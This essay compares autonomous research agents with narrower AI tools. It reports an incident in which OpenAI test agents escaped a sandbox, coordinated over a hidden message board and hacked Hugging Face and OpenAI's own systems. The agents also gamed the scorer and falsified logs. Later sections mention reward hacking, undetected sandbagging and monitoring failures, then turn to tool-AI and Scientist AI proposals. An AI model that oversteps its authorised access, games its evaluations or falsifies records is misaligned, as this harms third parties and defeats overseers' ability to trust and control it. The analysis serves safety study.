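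These figures don't measure how often agents cheat in everyday work, where most tasks have an honest solution. Research may resemble the tests more than most work does, because nobody knows in advance whether a new method will succeed. Bowkis and colleagues say that cheating and overselling seem to get worse on harder tasks, although many of the resulting errors are still fairly easy to catch.

### The Hugging Face incident

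In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security problems. To solve each one, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. These were security evaluations, not research assignments. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability and intended each agent to work alone without internet access.

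The agents found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. They then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI never intended to release the research model and has since deactivated it (OpenAI, 2026).

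Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. At most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched joined the attack, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew did so.

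According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used a user's account on another service, which OpenAI does not name.

The agents attacked OpenAI too. They gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

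OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected external process, rather than exhausted budgets, probably ended these agents' runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. At first the agents had seemed to want the test answers, as Fortune (2026) reported. But within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They had also read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check whether they had used the specified weakness. OpenAI's version did not make this check, so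 the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in at least 96 of the about 1,300 transcripts they studied, though all of these were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs used by its graders and monitors. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, which matters because supervisors depend on accurate logs.

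This behaviour was covert and strategic, so it has some features of scheming. However, the agents discussed it openly in their written reasoning, and they targeted the automated scorer with the immediate aim of getting a passing score. Wijk and colleagues saw no agent give fooling people as its reason. The investigation did not test whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

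The investigators had unusually good access, but their report has limits. OpenAI could remove confidential information, and the investigators could not run the main model themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions clearly told each agent to use only the specified weakness.

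### The four patterns

OpenAI identified four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and agents adopting goals from one another.

Reward hacking had begun in training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test environment, copied the original and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it. The interface had no way to set the time, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time directly. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had therefore strengthened the behaviour that later caused the incident.

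Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to keep looking for shortcuts. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. A better model may be able to solve some of them, though ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to use the board. OpenAI had let some of them do far more reasoning than its customers can buy.

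The unauthorised communication probably grew out of collaboration that OpenAI trains for. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents with an official collaboration tool, and it thinks some models generalised this to situations where they did not have the tool. An agent might leave a note for its own use, and another would find it and reply. In the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the rate of more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

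Once agents could communicate, they started to take on one another's goals. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because the user had not asked for it. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. One long-running agent sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active.

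Some agents abandoned their original tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence would predict this behaviour, which is better evidence for it than a thought experiment. But the agents' training in collaboration could also explain the behaviour, and they were still trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

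Not every agent took part. Some read the board, described the activity as unethical or as hacking, and left. Others stayed but objected to particular tactics. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another rejected the idea as manipulation of a real person. Some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. OpenAI does not say how many declined, but the high rate of participation on 11 July suggests that they were a small minority by then. Their refusals show that the models could recognise the problem, and many of the agents that joined had recognised it too, so ignorance is a poor explanation for what they did.

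### The missed warnings

The trouble started during ordinary training, two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent without internet access received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files. It tried and failed to break through the restriction. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file from a protein database and left a note asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some had reached the internet without permission.

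OpenAI had several chances to notice.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. | The sighting did not lead to a wider response. |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board in an ExploitGym run. | The on-call staff decided that the run did not need to stop. |
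| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashed the software service, and staff found that somebody had gained administrator access. | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also erased the board, and resumed security evaluations on 7 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. |
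| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials. | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and connected its agents to the breach the next day. |

Agents had set up a new board by 8 July, the day after the evaluations resumed. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the first board or did not understand its significance. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs. It also paused some training and tightened its controls.

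### Other incidents in 2026

Other developers soon reported similar events. ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) describes three attacks that Anthropic's models carried out during tests without the victims noticing. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that on 28 July Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used a fake identity to deceive people, hacked into a system without authorisation and tried to hide what it had done. The institute also disclosed a hack by GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company after Meta accidentally gave the model internet access.

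Among these cases, only OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident escaped a closed test. The other models already had internet access, whether or not their developers intended it. Their cases are therefore weaker evidence of whether agents can break out of a sandbox, but they show that models trained by more than one company go beyond their assigned targets.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from this list, because the numbers of trouble-free tasks and unnoticed incidents are unknown, but it does show that the problem extends beyond one test. Agents assigned to alignment research have also cheated.

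### Is autonomy to blame, or missing safeguards?

The Hugging Face incident fits the argument that autonomy itself is hazardous. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they did it with abilities that make a good researcher: persisting, trying other routes, sharing findings and dividing up the work. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, told ABC News that such strong capabilities should concern everyone when "we don't know how to make them safe". In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

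The link between reasoning effort and use of the message board is some of the most direct evidence for this view. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to break the limits set for them. Part of the increase may be because an agent that works longer has more chances to find the board. Even so, longer runs would still carry more risk, which matters to developers who want agents to work on research projects for days.

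Others blame the conditions of the test. OpenAI had asked the models to hack, given them tasks that may have had no solution, and removed many of the usual restraints. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that the incidents were a concern, "but not in a science fiction-y way". He thinks the models followed instructions and found a hole in the sandbox. He is only partly right about the Hugging Face case, because the agents disregarded both the target and the method in their instructions.

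OpenAI's follow-up experiments provide better support for the safeguards explanation. OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its assigned target during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run tested. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary, but a reduction that large shows that the same model can behave very differently when its instructions and surrounding software change.

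A hundredfold reduction may still not be enough at scale. Suppose that half of all agents would go beyond their target without safeguards, and that one in 200 would do so with safeguards. Out of 20,000 agents, 100 would still go beyond their target. In July, it took only one agent to start the new message board, and one to find the Hugging Face credentials that the others then used.

Monitoring could have caught some of those agents. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor used in its investigation after learning what to look for. Alerts also help only if people act on them. In June, the on-call staff had traced the suspicious activity to the agents' message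 board but let the run continue.

In *What Happened*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz counts four failures by OpenAI at the start of the affair. The company gave its models impossible training tasks, did not reward them for reporting the problem, had models that would hack rather than fail, and had no monitor that caught the attempts or led anyone to act. He thinks at least three would be easy to fix. Only the third concerns the models' own behaviour, and the first two probably made it worse.

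The two explanations are compatible. Training gave the models a tendency to exceed their limits, long autonomous runs gave them time to act on it, and weak safeguards let them succeed. The incident is strong evidence that OpenAI's safeguards in July were inadequate for agents this capable. It does not show that every feasible set of safeguards would fail, since OpenAI was not using all the safeguards it had.

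The safeguards explanation is less reassuring for research agents, however. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that research workloads often run without the safeguards it uses in its products, and an agent that trains and tests new models would work in that kind of environment. Developers have a good reason to turn off some protections when they measure dangerous abilities, but they can leave the monitors on, because reading an agent's reasoning does not make it worse at hacking.

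Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Developers can also try to change the models. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible ExploitGym task would go beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0.0%.

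The improvement is large, but it comes from a test modelled on a known failure, and a result of zero does not rule out rare failures. A week after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not show the model is reliable in other settings, partly because it can sometimes recognise a test. Astra is also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

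## Would narrower research tools suffice?

Research tools are enough for some scientific goals, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. They fall well short of research agents on long theoretical projects that a computer can carry out alone. People who favour tools hope to get most of the benefits of automated research without the failures described above, but they disagree about what to restrict. Some would limit an AI system's autonomy, some its generality, and some its opacity (how much of its workings nobody understands).

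### Leaving the decisions to people

Karnofsky (2012) made the best-known early case for "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, where he criticised the institute, which later became MIRI, for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. In his account, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would most increase some measure, given the available data. The tool then explains that action to the user, while the agent carries it out.

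Karnofsky's tool is restricted only in its autonomy. It could know about every subject and be far more intelligent than its users. If more data were needed, it would list what they should collect and why. He also thought people could stop approving particular steps once experience showed that those steps worked as intended. That is sensible, but a tool could then become an agent through a series of small changes that each looked justified.

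*Cyborgism* restricts autonomy differently. Kees and janus would use a language model trained only to continue text, with a person supplying the direction it lacks. Their main example is Loom, an interface that shows alternative continuations of a text as branches of a tree. A researcher might generate 20 continuations of a half-formed idea, delete 18 and branch again from the other two. Erratic output is useful here because one excellent idea can justify reading 19 bad ones.

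Researchers would have to do without the training that keeps a model on task. That would have been a modest loss in 2023, but it is a large one now because reinforcement learning has worked so well in coding and mathematics.

### Limiting generality or opacity

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that each do a bounded task. A translation system, one of Drexler's examples, might need to know a great deal about chemistry and history, but each job ends when it has translated the text, so it has no use for extra resources or a plan to stay switched on. The proposal therefore limits each system's task but not its knowledge. General ability comes from combining the services, some of which can be agents as long as their tasks are bounded.

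AI research is one of the services in Drexler's proposal. One system might propose a new design, another train it and a third test it. He expects this process to become fast and recursive, with strong human guidance for applications but relatively little for basic research. The proposal could therefore remove long-term goals from individual systems and still produce the acceleration described earlier.

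Drexler also gave little attention to general-purpose models that developers train once and then adapt to many jobs. A single such model can now translate, write code and prove theorems. A company can still give it a bounded task, but the limits depend on instructions and access controls because the model is capable of much more.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes restricting AI systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Aguirre would accept AlphaGo, which is superb at the board game Go but not at anything else, and a bot that bids in auctions, which is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. Systems that combine two of the properties would be carefully managed, and nobody would be allowed to build a system with all three at or above the level of top human experts. Governments would enforce this by capping the computing power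 that developers can use to train and run AI. Developers who combined the three properties would also be strictly liable for harm, even if they had not been negligent.

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter on tools in *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre sets two conditions for human control. People must make the important decisions, and any autonomous part of the system must come with a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Mathematical proof can guarantee simple properties of short programs, but nobody can yet offer such a guarantee for an agent built on a large language model. Read strictly, the second condition would therefore rule out today's research agents.

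*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), a more recent statement by a broad coalition, is less restrictive. It calls for "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" and opposes designs that let a system improve itself autonomously. It would require independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that might be hard to control. An agent that studies wetlands could pass such a review, but one that trains its own successor without human involvement would be prohibited.

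*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the AI company Conjecture, proposes restricting mainly the opacity of AI systems. Conjecture wants to build systems from parts that people understand, keep track of any remaining "Magic" (its word for computation that works without anyone understanding how), and hold the systems' abilities within a roughly human range. An organisation should be able to replace a person with such a system without drastically changing how the organisation behaves. This would allow the system a good deal of autonomy, so it need not be a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

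Conjecture concedes that its path is slower and gives an example from chess. Deep Blue, which relied on a lot of custom human work, was far weaker than AlphaZero, a simpler system that taught itself the game. Conjecture also withheld most of the technical details, so its proposal describes what a safe system should be like more than how to build one.

### Would a powerful tool be safe?

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* argues that a planner good enough to be worth having would already need risky abilities. His example is the Rubik's Cube. Computer scientists took about 30 years to show that some positions need at least 20 moves and to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They had to discover the structure of the problem and invent new methods, which they could not have done just by thinking harder about each cube. A tool that improved on humanity's best plans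 would likewise have to do original research and write its own code.

People might also be unable to check its advice. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn, the full explanation may be a search through billions of positions. Programmers could require the tool to give plans that people understand and like, but a system that chooses its words for their effect on readers has an incentive to manipulate them. Yudkowsky argues that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, not a specification a programmer could implement. He does not claim that any particular failure is certain.

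This is a serious problem for a tool that recommends strategies to a government, but it matters less for a tool whose answers people can test without trusting its explanation. A chemist, for example, can synthesise a proposed molecule and measure its properties, whatever reasoning produced it.

The essay *Tools want to become agents* raises another difficulty. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, the best plan may be to let the tool itself act, because it is one of the most effective of those resources. The user can refuse, but would then have to settle for a plan that the tool rates lower.

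### Will users turn tools into agents?

Gwern (2016) argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. The first is that people want results more than advice. A driver who asks for directions wants to arrive, and would prefer a car that drives itself. The second is that people contribute less as systems improve. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

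The second reason is that acting helps a system learn. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs fewer patients than one with a fixed plan. Similarly, an agent that chooses its next experiment can learn more from the same budget than a tool that must use whatever data it receives. Gwern adds a simple proof that the best agent can always match the best tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it has all of a tool's options and some others.

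The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting helps, and it compares only performance on the task. An agent that gets a better experimental result by breaking into a server counts as better unless the score includes the damage. The proof therefore explains why developers will be tempted to build agents, but it doesn't show that they should.

Language models support Gwern's prediction better than his account of learning. They acquired much of their ability by predicting existing text, without taking any actions. But developers soon connected them to other programs and trained them to carry out tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that this made commercial sense because users wanted it, and that training for effectiveness tends to make models more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. But o1 could already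 issue commands, so the episode doesn't show that a system without such access would find a way to act.

Turning a general-purpose model into a research agent now takes very little work. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, did it with ordinary coding agents, a statement of scope, a folder of papers, some software and an instruction to keep going, without building a system to manage the work. A limit on autonomy is therefore easy to undo if the underlying model is general. Restricting the model to a narrow task lasts longer, because no prompt will make AlphaFold choose a research topic.

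Competition makes voluntary limits harder to keep. A laboratory that uses only tools may lose discoveries, staff and funding to one that uses agents, and Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that no single company can control the pace when anyone with access to the models can run them. Karnofsky answered this objection by arguing that society should use security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Aguirre's caps are one way to do that, and he thinks they are practical because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips. If laboratories abandon a tools-only policy because of competition, that shows the policy needs enforcement, not that tools can't do the research.

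### How much do human steps slow research?

Agents that did half of a project instantly would only double its speed, as noted earlier. Gwern applies the same rule, known as Amdahl's law, to people who oversee high-frequency trading. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, the total speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 of which go to decisions and checks that people keep. If AI does the other 80 days of work 100 times as fast, that work takes 0.8 days and the whole project takes 20.8, a speed-up of about 4.8 times. If people keep only five days of the work, the speed-up is about 16.8 times.

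| Share of the work sped up | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Limit if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 50.3 times | 100 times |

Once AI is fast, making it faster saves little time. In the second row, even an infinitely fast system would save less than one more day, while cutting the time people spend from 20 days to five would save almost 15. The incentive to remove people therefore grows as the models improve, even if those people do their jobs well.

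Running several projects at once doesn't remove the limit, because each one still needs 20 days of somebody's time. But a fivefold speed-up would be enormous by the standards of most sciences, and an institution might reasonably settle for that to keep control. Some of the human time is also useful in itself because, as Drexler points out, people have to guide the development of an application if it is to do what they want.

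The calculation is different for laboratory work, because cells grow at the same speed whether a person or an AI is in charge. The table compares two invented projects that each took 100 days before AI. In both, people spent ten days on decisions. The laboratory project also had 50 days of physical experiments and 40 of analysis, while the theoretical project had 90 days of calculation and writing. AI does everything except the experiments 100 times as fast.

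| Project | People make the decisions | AI makes the decisions too |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 60.4 days | 50.5 days |
| Theoretical | 10.9 days | 1 day |

Removing people makes the laboratory project only about 1.2 times as fast, but the theoretical project almost 11 times as fast. Even the larger gain depends on how good the AI's decisions are. If an agent had to run the theoretical project ten times to choose one good direction, it would need about ten days and lose nearly all of the speedup.

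### Specialised systems and general agents

AlphaFold is the best example of what a narrow tool can do. A biologist chooses a protein, and AlphaFold predicts its structure. In 2012, Yudkowsky used protein folding as an example of an answer that people would have to take on faith. Nobody can follow AlphaFold's calculation in detail, but a laboratory can test the prediction by measuring the real structure. A predicted structure does not show whether a protein cures a disease, and finding that out takes much longer than measuring the structure.

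Bounded systems have also succeeded in mathematics. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, pair a language model that generates candidate solutions with a program that scores them, and have found new constructions and algorithms. As Gusev and Bernal Neira explain, a person has to formulate each problem and supply a way to score the answers that takes little compute. Many important problems have no such scoring method until someone has solved them.

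General models have gone further on problems of that kind. In August 2026, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points of a function all lie on one line. The model chose the mathematical approach and coordinated about 60 subagents. It proved that more than 66% of the points lie on the line, up from the previous record of about 42%, but did not settle the hypothesis. Mathematicians then condensed and checked the argument.

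Two projects on the equations of fluid flow allow a rough comparison between human-steered and autonomous research. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge worked with Claude and Codex for about a year. In August 2026 they proved that solutions of two systems of fluid equations can become infinite in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. In September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had proved the corresponding result for the more famous Navier–Stokes equations in 88 hours.

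The agents were much faster, but the comparison is not fair. OpenAI's run cost several million dollars or more at list prices, according to an outside estimate, and both projects followed earlier work on the same approach. Buckmaster says OpenAI started its run after hearing of his team's progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his Codex prompts. The case does at least show that mathematicians who steer a general model can produce results close to the frontier.

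In the natural sciences, general models are getting better at the computing work that specialists do. Terminal-Bench Science is a set of 70 tasks from real research workflows, such as running simulations and fitting models to data. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10% of them, Claude Fable 5.1 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. These are single tasks with defined results, so the scores are not evidence that the models can run a laboratory.

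Specialised and general systems also work together. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* describes ChemCrow and CACTUS, chemistry agents in which a language model chooses which specialised programs to use to predict reactions or estimate the properties of molecules. Better narrow tools can therefore make general agents more capable, so investing in tools is not necessarily an alternative to developing agents. Combining the two also creates a risk of error, because a small mistake in a program's settings can make the result scientifically invalid.

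### What do people add?

Gusev and Bernal Neira first assumed that a person should supply the ideas and judgement while AI supplied speed, and they built several generations of human-steered tools on that assumption. None produced a body of meaningful results. When they stopped directing the agents, they had results within a day. In a few weeks the agents produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. In a sixth area the agents could only propose laboratory experiments, which nobody has yet carried out.

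The two researchers conclude that their involvement mostly made the agents stop and wait. That is plausible, but they changed the models as well as the method, and most of the output came from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They also compared the agents with tools they had designed themselves, and those tools may not have been very good. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but estimate a full review would take them months.

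Ganesan's results in quantum information, described earlier, suggest the opposite. His agent set new records with a human operator but only matched existing records without one. As in the other study, the problems differed between the two conditions, so neither study isolates the effect of human direction. The results may differ because the tasks did. Ganesan's operator picked problems where a new record was possible and wrote reliable checkers, whereas Gusev and Bernal Neira wanted steady progress across a broad area and had no single score to improve.

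A person in the loop can also make results worse. In an experiment with 758 consultants, those who used a language model did much better on tasks within its abilities but worse on a task of similar difficulty that it could not do. Research tools have the same weakness when their users can't tell which tasks the tools can do.

Most scientists who use AI report smaller gains than either study suggests. In a 2026 survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, 637 American and British scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. If they work 40 hours a week and use the saved time equally well, that is a speed-up of about 1.2 times. By the formula above, even infinitely fast AI would produce only this speed-up if it took over about a sixth of the work. The figure reflects how scientists use AI now, so better tools could produce larger gains.

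### Which goals have tools served?

Tools have been enough where people can state a question precisely and check the answer with reasonable effort. They have predicted protein structures, found mathematical constructions that a program can score, and saved researchers time on routine work. General models have also helped to prove new results about fluid equations while skilled mathematicians chose the direction of the work.

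Narrower tools have not matched agents at spending weeks exploring a whole theoretical field, or at trying hundreds of approaches to a problem with no score to guide the search. They also cannot meet OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher, because OpenAI defines that goal by how little people have to do.

Aguirre thinks that society would lose "surprisingly little" by relying on tools, but admits that cures for some diseases would arrive later. He argues that waiting is still better, because almost everyone could enjoy the benefits of more powerful systems once someone had made them safe. This understates the harm to people who would die of those diseases during the wait. But the calculation above favors tools most in medicine, because experiments and clinical trials take so much of the time whether or not a person makes the decisions. Agents save the most time in mathematics, software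 and AI research, where little physical work slows them down. A policy of using only tools would therefore slow medicine relatively little, and would have its largest effect on the kind of research that could make AI progress too fast to control.

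## Can an AI do science without pursuing goals?

In principle, an AI could form theories, weigh the evidence for them and suggest experiments without preferring any particular outcome. Nobody has shown that such a system would work at the scale of today's leading models. Connecting it to a program that acts on its answers could also turn the combination into an agent.

The most developed design is Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 as an alternative to the generalist agents they consider too dangerous. They argue that a dangerous agent needs three things: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to it) and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. Scientist AI would have broad intelligence, unlike narrow tools such as AlphaFold, but it would only output probabilities, and its training is meant to give it no preferences.

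### A world model and an inference machine

Scientist AI has two parts. The first, the world model, generates theories about the causes and effects that could explain the data. A theory gets more weight if it makes the data likely and less if it takes longer to state. If *D* is the data and *L* is the length of theory *T* in bits, the weight is:

P(*T* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *T*) × 2^(−*L*)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the weights are scaled to add up to 1. If two theories fit the data equally well but one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight.

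The second part, the inference machine, takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y* and estimates the probability that *Y* is correct. In words, it multiplies the probability of *Y* under each theory by that theory's weight, then adds up the results. In symbols:

P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *Tᵢ*) × P(*Tᵢ* | *D*)

An ordinary neural network can learn just one of several explanations that fit its training data equally well, and then give wrong answers with high confidence. Averaging over the explanations instead gives an answer that reflects how much they disagree.

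Scientist AI would also treat text differently from a language model, which learns to write what a person might write. If Scientist AI's data included the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", it would record only that somebody wrote this, and would separately estimate the probability that the sentence is true. Bengio and colleagues hope this would let the system explain human errors, lies and ambitions without imitating them.

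The proposal separates the world model from the inference machine because knowing how something works can be much simpler than answering questions about it. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page of code, but no computer can calculate perfect play. AlphaGo became superhuman by learning from games generated with those rules. The inference machine could likewise train on cases generated by the world model, including dangerous situations that are rare in real data. However, this approach has worked better where people supplied the rules than where a system had to learn them.

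### Blocking harmful actions

Bengio and colleagues would also use Scientist AI as a guardrail, which checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks any whose estimated probability of harm is above a set limit. Suppose that a research agent wants to run a downloaded program on its company's servers, and that the harm to avoid is a loss of data. The guardrail has three theories about the program, with these invented weights and probabilities:

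| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program is ordinary | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| It has a serious bug | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| It contains malware | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.0232 |

The average is about 2.3%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the action. If the guardrail used only the most likely theory, it would estimate the risk at 0.1% and allow the action. The malware theory has only 5% of the weight but accounts for 86% of the estimated risk.

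The average is reliable only if the weights are. An earlier paper by Bengio and others, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), proves a more cautious bound on the true risk. The bound is the largest figure in the last column for any single theory, here 0.02, divided by δ × *p*, where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails and *p* is the weight the true theory had before any data came in. If δ is 10% and *p* is 50%, the bound is 40%. If *p* is only 10%, the bound is 200%, which is useless because no probability can exceed 100%. The bound therefore helps only if the true theory was considered reasonably plausible from the start.

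### Choosing experiments

In the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues describe, Scientist AI suggests experiments and people carry them out. The results join the data, the weights change and the cycle repeats. The system compares experiments by their information gain, the amount by which they are expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. If *H*(*T*) is that uncertainty in bits, the gain from experiment *e* is:

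gain(*e*) = *H*(*T*) − E[*H*(*T* | result of *e*)]

E is the average over the possible results. If every theory predicts the same result, the gain is zero. There are too many possible experiments to compare them all, so another neural network would learn to propose those with a high expected gain. It would be trained on simulations, each made by picking an experiment and a theory, then generating a result that fits the theory.

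The most informative experiment is not always the most useful. In the example above, a test that showed for certain whether the program was ordinary would gain 0.88 bits, while a perfect test for malware would gain only 0.29. But the malware test would find nothing 95% of the time, and that result would reduce the estimated risk to 0.34% and let the agent go ahead. The more informative test would clear the program only 70% of the time. Choosing between the tests therefore requires somebody to decide what the experiments are for.

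A system that picks experiments for their information gain is choosing actions for their effects, so goal-seeking could return at this step. The easiest way to get information may be to interfere with its source or break into someone else's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Bengio and colleagues recognise this risk and would rule out experiments that involve hacking, leave the system's own computations out of the world it reasons about, and have a guardrail check each proposal.

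These precautions are most convincing when people carry out the experiments. Scientist AI is then a research tool, although a very general one. Automating an entire project would also mean automating the choice and execution of experiments, and the proposal does not show that a system could do this without becoming an agent.

### What has LawZero achieved?

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop safer AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropic backers and that the new AI was still being built. LawZero has also received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*, describes a generator that supplies creative ideas and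 a neutral estimator that checks them.

Researchers have made more progress on the theory. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with its guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an accepted amount. Such a predictor would usually have to rate many harmful steps as safe.

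The proof groups all possible predictors by their training loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. At every stage of training:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

For example, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Nobody can calculate the real values, so the argument depends on the reasons for expecting both to be small.

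The main reason to expect a small *C* is that the predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and nothing in training rewards it for what happens after people use its answers. Developers are not even allowed to choose between two versions by checking which one's predictions turned out better after release. Training therefore does not directly favour dangerous predictors, although it could still favour them by accident.

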